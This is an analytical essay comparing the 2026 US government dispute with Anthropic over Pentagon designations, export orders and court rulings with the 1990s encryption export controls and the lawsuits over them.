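Mythos also raised the question of who in the government should examine a powerful model before its public release. The Next Web describes three camps. One camp, Commerce officials, wanted CAISI to do the testing under voluntary agreements, and on 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Days later the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. CAISI's staff had orders to take it down but did not know why.

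National security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to run the evaluations. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office led by Sean Cairncross that coordinates cybersecurity policy, proposed a large evaluation center within the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The third camp, officials close to the industry, thought any regulation would slow American companies down. They included David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had run Trump's AI policy. He had stepped back earlier in the year but still had influence with the president.

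The intelligence officials had a reasonable argument, since people feared Mythos for its ability to break into computers, and the government's best judges of that ability work in the intelligence agencies. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating with spies and that other countries would regard the tests as part of a weapons program. The Clipper chip's failure to find buyers supports Commerce's argument. A French or Japanese bank might be similarly wary of an AI model that American spies had examined first, especially since the spies could have learned its weaknesses early.

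Trump called off the signing of an executive order planned for 21 May at the last minute, saying he worried it could "dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Sacks and others had convinced him that the order's 90-day review was too strict and would help Chinese competitors.

The officials who wanted faster action also quarreled among themselves. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and critical infrastructure, and that the two disagreed over whose job it was. Its sources were several officials and other insiders, all unnamed. In June, sources told Axios for *Inside the White House's AI power center* that the clash had deepened and that Cairncross believed Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston,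 said on the record that the two men were working closely together.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government would have up to 30 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the May draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of consultation.

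The Next Web had described the cancelled order as giving CAISI a formal mandate and requiring companies to report to the government. This description is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts, so it may refer to an earlier version of the order.

The industry's allies got a shorter review that companies could decline. Commerce gained a place in the process, although Treasury, the NSA and CISA kept the first tasks. The compromise lasted ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Unnamed sources told Axios that before the letter, people had thought Lutnick was out of favor and had a weak understanding of his department's jurisdiction. Afterward he led talks on access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. His power to send a letter under the export laws had mattered much more than his place in the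 consultation process.

Cairncross, the White House science office, Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA were all drawn into the talks to restore the models, according to sources in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). One source said Washington had involved far more agencies than anyone would expect for a single technical issue. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reported that, in an Axios interview released on 19 June, Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly". In February he had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

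By early August the administration had settled on a framework for sharing new models with the government before release, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). That month officials told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that the government would check whether new models could help make biological weapons, break into classified systems, or reach the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review does not cover open models, including Chinese ones. An unnamed executive complained to the New York Times that this made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

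On 29 September the White House unveiled another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the AI industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Both orders can be revoked as quickly as they were issued. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government.

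### Contradictory signals in the fall

On 1 September Lutnick told Axios that "We trust Anthropic" and said the company had done what the administration asked (*Lutnick*, 2026). The next day he introduced Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who had handled much of the June negotiation, to G20 ministers. He also told Bloomberg Television that Anthropic had "gotten religion". On 3 September Michael posted on X that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and its contractors (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Says Its Anthropic Ban Is On, Despite Lutnick Remarks*, 2026).

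Lutnick and Michael were each right about their own departments. Lutnick had complained that people could get around the safeguards on two models, which Anthropic could address. Michael objected to two contract terms that Anthropic would not change. Lin had ruled for Anthropic a few days earlier, but the Pentagon's other designation, under FASCSA, remained in force. The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

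In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began over the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be expensive and change how it designs its models, Axios reported.

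If FTC lawyers decide that Anthropic's safeguards fell short, one part of the government will be pressing the company for more restraint while another excludes it for refusing to give up two restraints. The demands concern different products, and Anthropic could in principle satisfy both. But the inquiry makes it riskier for any AI company to respond to Pentagon pressure by loosening safeguards in all its products.

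Most recently, after Trump met President Xi of China in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement. If it is American policy, it comes close to one of the two limits that the Pentagon refused to accept in a contract.

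### What is different from the 1990s

From April on, most agencies took the positions one would expect from the encryption dispute. Officials who protect banks and power lines wanted the best tool for finding security flaws in them, while military officials did not want a supplier to limit what they could do. As in the 1980s, the Commerce Department disliked giving intelligence agencies control of a commercial industry. In the weeks after 27 February, however, nearly all officials had obeyed the president regardless of their agency's mission.

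The NSA's position is the biggest change. In the 1990s the agency wanted American companies to sell weaker encryption products abroad, but now it wants the strongest version of Mythos it can get. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic therefore has a satisfied user inside the department that is trying to exclude it, which no encryption company had.

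That may not help much. The NSA's director reports to Hegseth, and the agency seems to have asked for an exception to the ban rather than an end to it. Once it has the exception, it has less reason to push for more.

Commerce's role has also changed. In the 1990s, its officials relayed the industry's complaints about export controls that other agencies wanted. In June 2026, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic under his own signature, and by September he was vouching for the company. Commerce still promotes American business, but an AI company may now have to meet the department's demands first.

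The White House made the final decisions in both disputes, but in very different ways. The encryption review that Clinton's national security adviser ordered in 1993 came after the Clipper announcement, but it still let agencies put their objections in writing. In 2026 the main decisions came in a social media post and a cancelled ceremony. The decisions also changed faster in 2026. Seven weeks after Trump's order to drop Anthropic, his chief of staff met with Amodei.

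Despite this speed, the government still has no single policy. Trump has said since June that Anthropic is no threat, yet he has not told Hegseth to withdraw the designation. He may not want to undercut his own lawyers while the cases continue, or he may be content to let each secretary run his own department. Either way, the Pentagon's ban has survived the president's change of mind, which favors the forecast that the Pentagon will go on excluding Anthropic whatever the rest of the government does. In the 1990s, the security agencies lost ground once the White House stopped believing in their policy, but this time they have not had to give way, at least on what the Pentagon buys.

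Congress has also not yet specified by statute whether Commerce, the NSA or anyone else should test AI models before release, so nobody had to account to Congress when CAISI's announcement disappeared from the NIST website in May. The Computer Security Act at least put NIST in charge of civilian standards. A similar law would not necessarily have saved CAISI's role, given how much NIST signed away in 1989. But because the Act existed, GAO could compare the 1989 agreement with it and tell Congress what NIST had given up.

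## What the courts decided in each dispute

People who object to an agency's decision can usually sue, even when Congress has left open which agency is in charge. Three Americans sued over the encryption controls in the 1990s, and Anthropic sued over its exclusion in March 2026. The encryption lawsuits probably changed one part of the rules, but the common belief that they ended the controls, above all through Daniel Bernstein's case, is mostly false. Anthropic's two cases therefore may not be the best guide to how its dispute will end.

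### Three lawsuits over source code

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. Officials said their export controls did not cover the book. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, they told him it was a munition.

Officials restricted the code on disk but not in print because a user could turn the files on the disk into working programs in minutes, while a foreign reader would need time to type in the printed code and could make mistakes. In 1997 supporters of PGP showed how little this obstacle mattered by printing the program's source code as a set of books, exporting the books legally, and having volunteers in Europe scan them back into a computer.

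Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled against him in *Karn v. Department of State*. Richey did not review the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List because the arms export law barred courts from doing so. On the First Amendment claim, he assumed that the code was speech but upheld the rule because he concluded that the government was regulating what the disk could do, not the ideas on it. Under the test for such rules, called intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires.

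An appeals court sent Karn's case back to the lower court in 1997 because Clinton had moved encryption to the Commerce Control List. Karn never got a ruling on the main question under the new controls.

Bernstein had more success in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. In 1993 the State Department told him he needed a license for all of it, including the paper. It reversed its decision on the paper only after he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, in San Francisco, ruled for him three times in 1996 and 1997, and the government appealed.

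On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Patel by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to convey ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. She therefore concluded that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, such as firm deadlines and a prompt hearing before a judge, and Fletcher found the encryption rules inadequate on both counts. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought source code was mainly a way of controlling a computer.

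Fletcher stressed that her ruling was narrow. It did not cover object code, the compiled form that a computer runs and that companies like Netscape sold. Less than five months later, on 30 September, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so nobody could cite it as precedent. Commerce published its January 2000 rules before the rehearing took place, and the court returned the case to Patel. Bernstein challenged the new rules as well, but in 2003 Patel dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a "concrete threat" against him.

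The third plaintiff was Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland who wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, including the code, but needed a license to export the programs in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code is mostly functional and only occasionally expressive.

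In *Junger v. Daley*, on 4 April 2000, a three-judge panel of the Sixth Circuit disagreed, holding unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They did not strike down the export controls, but told the trial court to apply intermediate scrutiny, the test Richey had used, and to take account of the January rules. Only Junger's case, of the three, left a lasting appellate precedent in favor of the person suing, and it came three months after the government had relaxed the controls.

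### What the lawsuits changed

When the White House loosened export controls on 56-bit products in September 1998, Patel was the only judge who had ruled against the controls. Her order protected only Bernstein's own work, and the Ninth Circuit had put it on hold during the appeal, so it seems unlikely to have prompted the White House's decision.

The second retreat, in September 1999, came four months after the Ninth Circuit's decision, so it is more plausible that the ruling influenced it. The government had asked for a rehearing and might have lost again. A loss in the Supreme Court would have bound Congress as well as Commerce. But the announcement mainly loosened controls on compiled programs, which Fletcher's opinion did not cover, and the votes in the House explain it better.

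The lawsuits are a good explanation for one smaller change in the January 2000 rules, which let people post publicly available source code on the internet without prior review, as long as they told the government where it was. That is close to what Bernstein had asked for in 1995. No appeals court issued a lasting judgment against the technical review that Commerce kept.

In November 1996, seven months after Patel first held that code was speech, Clinton ordered encryption export controls moved to the Commerce Department. Anticipating the speech argument, he wrote that software needed controls because of its "functional capacity, rather than because of any possible informational value". Richey had upheld the controls on much the same basis that spring.

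### Zimmermann and Apple

Two of the best-known encryption disputes ended without a ruling on the main question. In one, federal prosecutors in California investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years over the spread of PGP, then closed the case in January 1996 without giving a reason. A trial would have had to settle whether putting a program on an American network that foreigners can reach counts as exporting it, and whether Zimmermann was responsible for what other people did with his program. While those questions remained open, other programmers had good reason to be careful.

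The second dispute was over Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI open a dead terrorist's iPhone. Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge in California, had ordered the company to write software that would let agents guess the passcode without the phone erasing itself. She relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple argued that the act did not authorize her order, and that forcing it to write code meant forcing it to speak. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a postponement. A week later, it told the court that it had got into the phone without Apple's help.

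In Brooklyn that February, another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused to issue a similar order in a drug case. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal when someone supplied the passcode. No higher court ever resolved the disagreement between the two magistrate judges.

Apple's argument could matter to an AI company. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions was close to what Pym had ordered. If some of those restrictions come from training, Anthropic's engineers would have to retrain the model against the company's wishes to remove them. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no judge has had to decide whether the government can compel that.

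### Why Anthropic had to sue twice

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two statutes at once, Section 3252 and FASCSA. They look alike but differ in ways that turned out to matter.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that agencies buy more generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
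| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a supplier can object | An ordinary federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |

Section 3252 does not reserve challenges for one court, so Anthropic challenged that designation before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. It relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. Neither court could overturn the designation being challenged in the other, so Anthropic has to win both cases to end the exclusion.

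The California case was also broader, because Anthropic asked Lin to review Trump's order to all the agencies, Hegseth's post about military contractors and the formal designation. The Washington case concerned the FASCSA exclusion. In its brief there, Anthropic (2026) complained that it did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. It had already been in court for ten days.

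### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. A judge can grant summary judgment without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

The main claim was retaliation under the First Amendment. A plaintiff has to show that it said something the Constitution protects, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from saying it again, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same even without the speech.

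Anthropic had plenty of evidence about the government's motive. In his post announcing the designation, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Emil Michael's risk memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had said nothing publicly about its refusal.

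Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the Pentagon had tolerated the restrictions for two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances, and nobody there recorded a supply chain concern until newspapers reported the disagreement. Second, if Anthropic could secretly tamper with a future model whatever the contract said, as the government argued, then its refusal to sign could not by itself explain the designation. The second reason seems weaker to me, because officials might sincerely have thought that a supplier willing to sign was less likely to cheat.

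Lin also had to decide whether the government was acting as a customer or as a regulator of the general public. It gets more latitude with its own employees and contractors than with the public, under a line of cases that began with *Pickering* (1968), about a schoolteacher fired for a letter to a newspaper. Lin held that these cases did not apply because the government had done more than stop buying from Anthropic. Hegseth had ordered every military contractor to end all commercial dealings with the company, and Trump had shut it out of agencies that have nothing to do with defense. She added that Anthropic would also win under the *Pickering* test, which is more lenient to the government. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

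On due process, Lin found that the government had both damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. Before doing both, the government normally has to give notice and a chance to respond, unless there is an emergency. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. She wrote that if anyone had shown Anthropic the memo, it could quickly have corrected Michael's belief that it was able to switch Claude off.

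She then turned to Section 3252. She read its definition of supply chain risk as covering hidden acts by a hostile party, such as slipping malicious code into a product, and not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had broken its own procedures as well:

- The law requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none of them discussed any.
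- Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it, and he was also the man negotiating with Anthropic.
- Michael's memo was ready one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, which suggested to Lin that officials had found the reasons afterward.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which he announced in a post, was the easiest issue to decide. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban but argued that nobody should have taken the post literally, though it had refused to withdraw it. Lin set the ban aside.

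Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products, because the company had cited a few procurement statutes in passing and had not shown that the president lacked the authority. Anthropic also lost some claims against Commerce, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because the record did not show that their steps were final. Four other bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board, won outright because they had taken no action against Anthropic. Lin's order also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary lawful means, as she noted several times.

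### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Anthropic had estimated its possible losses at hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

The Pentagon then reconsidered its decision, as Anthropic had the right to request, and reaffirmed the exclusion on 3 June. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the company filed a second petition against the new decision to preserve its right to object. The court joined the two petitions.

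Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the 25 September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They upheld the exclusion on all three grounds that Anthropic contested.

The first issue was the statute, FASCSA, which refers to "any person", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. Katsas found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems carried a risk the law covers. He relied on Claude's built-in restrictions, which had stopped government users more than once, and on the disagreement about an overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". On this reading, a supplier can create a supply chain risk by openly designing a product to refuse things its customer may want.

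On the second issue, due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and had then given it a fair chance to respond. Morse describes the ruling as approving an immediate blacklisting on urgent national security grounds.

The third issue was the First Amendment. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because it supports more regulation of AI. If that description is right, the exclusion was a purchasing decision and not censorship, since suppliers routinely lose sales when they refuse a buyer's terms.

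I think the majority's argument is weakest where it moves from built-in restrictions to the two disputed limits, which were only contract terms. The majority's best answer is that nobody can rule out the model refusing at a bad moment, but that worry applies to every large model the Pentagon buys.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling and argues that the words of members of Congress point to different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling has left contractors less certain about what could count as a supply chain risk.

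Lin interpreted a law about adversaries and Katsas interpreted a law about any person, so both could be right about their own statutes. But the rulings conflict on why the Pentagon acted. The same officials made both designations on the same day after the same argument, so Hegseth can't have been mainly punishing criticism under one statute and mainly enforcing a contract term under the other.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

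The third judge on the panel, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so the panel did not split along party lines.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary is almost certainly missing the word "not", because that position would have put her in agreement with the majority on its central point. She could have dissented over notice or free speech instead, but this would be a strange way to summarize such a dissent. Her remarks at the oral argument on 19 May also fit the corrected version. Katsas and Rao asked whether judges could second-guess Hegseth at all, while Henderson sharply criticized his decision, as Bloomberg Government reported.

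If she did reject the majority's reading of the definition, she was close to Lin's position even though FASCSA is the broader law. Both statutes include the words "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". A reader can reasonably take "otherwise manipulate", at the end of that list, to mean similarly underhanded conduct. The majority reads the phrase more broadly than the terms before it, which is possible, since Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person", presumably for a reason.

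Henderson's opposition developed over time. She sat on the panel that refused to suspend the exclusion in April, and the docket records no dissent from that order.

### Three facts and two readings

Both courts had much the same history in front of them and gave three parts of it very different weight.

The first is Claude's refusal of some prompts from the CDC in 2025. The majority held that refusals like these show Anthropic's restrictions can stop government work. Lin noted that nothing in the record suggests the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. I agree with Lin on what the episode shows about Anthropic's intentions. But the majority's argument doesn't depend on bad intentions if the only question is whether a model might fail to do what an officer asks.

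The second is the Anthropic executive's question about the overseas operation. Katsas described it as a contract dispute, but Michael's own memo called that use of Claude "clearly permitted" by the contract, and Amodei had no objection to the use, so there was little to dispute. The record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, disliked the operation, or meant something else.

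The third is Michael's "very close here" email of 4 March. Lin took it as a sign that Michael did not believe his own memo. The government argued instead that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating if the designation had been about speech. Lin replied that officials may have been willing to make a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public.

The email is easy to explain on Katsas's theory. If the problem was a missing contract term, a company could fix it by agreeing to the term. The email is much harder to explain on the theory the government argued in California, where it said it feared a poisoned model. The government should not be close to a deal with a company it suspects of poisoning one. The Pentagon benefited from having two courts, because the explanation that worked better in Washington was one it had undermined in San Francisco.

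### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A rehearing requires the agreement of a majority of the active judges. They had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse said they would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that sided with the executive.

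Anthropic could also argue that the due process ruling is hard to reconcile with the Hesai decision, under which a Chinese company on a military blacklist was entitled to advance notice that Anthropic, an American company with a Top Secret clearance, apparently was not. The day after the Hesai decision came out, Anthropic's lawyers sent the panel a new ruling, presumably that one. The urgency provision in FASCSA may justify the difference, but that depends heavily on whether there was any urgency, and the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude.

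The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It was still paused when Lin issued her final decision, and no Ninth Circuit ruling has been reported since.

The Pentagon's exclusion remains in effect for now because the D.C. Circuit never suspended it. Lin's ruling matters mostly outside the Pentagon. It stops civilian agencies from carrying out Trump's order and lets military contractors use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

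Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back in military systems. Hegseth could decline to buy it, citing the "any lawful use" requirement. The third prediction, that the Pentagon will still bar Anthropic's products at the end of 2027, could prove false as worded if a court strikes down the formal exclusion, though little would change in practice.

### Speech, punishment and purchasing

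Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish something, and the government told them to get a license first. Neither was selling to the government or seeking anything else from it. Their cases depended on whether source code counts as speech, a question that hardly comes up in Anthropic's. Anthropic alleges that the government punished it for what Amodei wrote and said, though nobody stopped him from publishing his essays.

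Since 1996 the Supreme Court has held that the government may not end a contract in retaliation for a contractor's speech on public issues. It has also long held that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms. Anthropic's cases depend almost entirely on where a judge draws the line between those rules. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, accepts that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business", and that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. He disagrees with Lin about how much the government may demand from a supplier it depends on in war.

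A refusal is hard to separate from the explanation for it. Anthropic said publicly that AI was not ready to choose targets on its own, and it refused to sell Claude for that purpose. Katsas saw this as a supplier rejecting a contract term, while Lin saw the government punishing a company for its opinion. If the Pentagon had quietly let the contract lapse and bought from OpenAI, Anthropic would probably have had no case. The posts by Trump and Hegseth made it possible for Anthropic to argue about more than a lost sale.

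The encryption precedents would matter more if officials tried to stop a developer from publishing an open-weight model. The developer could cite *Junger*, but the Sixth Circuit protected source code in that case because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas, and nobody reads a model's billions of weights that way. A judge might still treat publishing the weights as speech, perhaps because other researchers study them, and then apply the test under which Karn lost. Anthropic would have trouble making even that argument because it keeps its models on computers that it or its partners control.

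Courts have moved much faster this time. Bernstein waited more than four years for an appellate ruling, while Lin blocked the government 17 days after Anthropic sued, soon enough to keep customers who might otherwise have left. But the speed helped Anthropic mostly with people who already wanted to use Claude. Judges were least willing, or able, to order the customer that had rejected its terms to return.

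## Whether export controls on encryption and on AI models held

Export controls on encryption could not stop a determined user, but for most of the 1990s they kept encryption weak for most people, who never choose it and use whatever comes with their software. The usual view is that the controls failed, because the mathematics was public, anyone abroad could download PGP, and foreign companies sold strong products of their own. The encryption lawsuits were about whether the controls were legal, so the judges had little reason to ask whether they worked.

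Within hours of the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, every user lost access to two models. No encryption rule ever had that effect. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later.

### The 40-bit limit

From 1992, American companies could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its keys had no more than 40 bits and it used one of two approved ciphers. Officials considered stronger products case by case, and let some financial systems use the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES). Both approved ciphers were trade secrets of RSA Data Security, which took part in the deal, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005). Whitfield Diffie helped invent the public-key methods used in online shopping, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that opposed the controls.

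How weak is a 40-bit key? In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, priced the equipment an attacker would need. One of their examples was a $200 programmable chip from AT&T that could test 30 million keys a second. Dividing the number of possible keys by that speed gives the time one chip would need to try them all:

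| Key length | Possible keys | Time for one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 × 10¹² | About 10 hours |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 76 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 3.6 × 10²³ years |

An attacker finds the key, on average, after trying half of the possible keys. Several chips can divide the search, so a $10,000 set of 25 would find a 40-bit key in about 12 minutes and a 56-bit key in about a year and a half. The extra chips make no practical difference against a 128-bit key.

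Encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so the short keys saved users little. Blaze and his colleagues recommended at least 75 bits immediately and 90 bits for new systems whose data had to stay secret for 20 years. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, which adds about 14 bits in 20 years. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, had hired them. The alliance wanted this answer, but the division behind the 14 bits is easy to check.

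The 40-bit limit did not suit the NSA especially well either. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages for recording. If few messages are encrypted, encryption itself is a sign that a message is worth recording. If many are, even weakly, the equipment has to record far too much. The NSA therefore had a reason to want as little encryption in use as possible, whatever the key length.

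### Breaking keys in public

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a message encrypted with the short keys of Netscape's international edition and challenged people to break it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke it in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. He reported in *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995) that he had tried a little more than half the possible keys. Later that summer volunteers broke a second message in under 32 hours.

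In January 1997, RSA Data Security, which wanted looser export rules, began offering prizes for breaking test messages it had encrypted. One message, "This is why you should use a longer key," was encrypted with a 40-bit key. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke it within hours using about 250 idle university computers.

The 56-bit DES messages took longer at first:

| Solved | Who broke it | Time |
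|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | Volunteers' computers on the internet | About 140 days from the start of the contest |
| February 1998 | Tens of thousands of computers on the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | One machine, built for under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

*A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* describes the 1997 effort, which Rocke Verser, Matt Curtin and Justin Dolske led. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) owned the machine and documented its design in *Cracking DES*. EFF (1999) announced the last record. By luck, the 56-hour search found the key after covering only a quarter of the possible keys, so a typical search would have taken about twice as long.

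The government's own standards office, NIST, accepted the result. In January 1999, it proposed a stronger version of DES and wrote that it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications" (quoted in Young, 1999, *NIST Credits Deep Crack*). NIST and the export licensing office both belonged to the Commerce Department, which four months earlier had made 56-bit products, such as those using DES, easy to export as a concession to industry. Commerce was now letting companies freely sell abroad encryption that it no longer recommended to other federal agencies.

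The EFF's machine also showed that two 1996 estimates of how hard DES was to break were wrong in opposite directions. Blaze's group had estimated that $300,000 of custom chips could find a key in three hours on average. The EFF's machine, built on a slightly smaller budget, needed more than four days, so the industry's experts had greatly overstated the danger. An unsigned paper that circulated in Congress in June 1996, apparently from the NSA, understated it by much more. The paper used the example of a $30 million supercomputer that would need up to 453 days to try every key. Two years later, the EFF's machine could do it in about nine days and cost less than a hundredth as much.

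### Foreign products and lost sales

Software companies also argued that foreign competitors would sell whatever Americans could not. The Commerce Department and the NSA released a joint study of this claim in January 1996. It found that American software companies still dominated the world market and that some foreign products were weaker than their labels suggested. It also found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. This evidence is more useful than most because the NSA wanted to keep the controls, while the Commerce Department heard the complaints about them.

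By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and 167 of the products used strong ciphers. The researchers worked with the research arm of Network Associates, which owned PGP and had an obvious interest in the result, but a list of named products is hard to inflate by much. In 1997, Sun Microsystems had tried to supply its foreign customers with encryption software written in Moscow.

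The count's weakness is that it measured what people could buy, not what they used. A bank could order one of the 167 strong products, but a shopper in Lyon used the browser that came with the computer.

The estimates of lost sales deserve less trust. In 1996 the Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented the chief executives of big computer makers, predicted losses of up to $60 billion a year by 2000. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank with corporate funders, put the cost to the American economy at roughly $35 billion to $96 billion over five years from 1998. The National Research Council's committee thought the loss was at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The largest figures depended on counting sales of whole computer systems that customers might refuse because the security was too weak, and they assumed the rules would stay in place. The government relaxed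 the rules in 1998 and 2000, so nobody can check the forecasts against what happened.

### What the leaky controls achieved

The security agencies responded that a leaky control can still delay the wide use of strong encryption, and that a delay of several years is valuable to an agency that reads foreign messages every day. They needed ordinary offices abroad to keep using weak ciphers, even if some foreign engineers could write strong ones.

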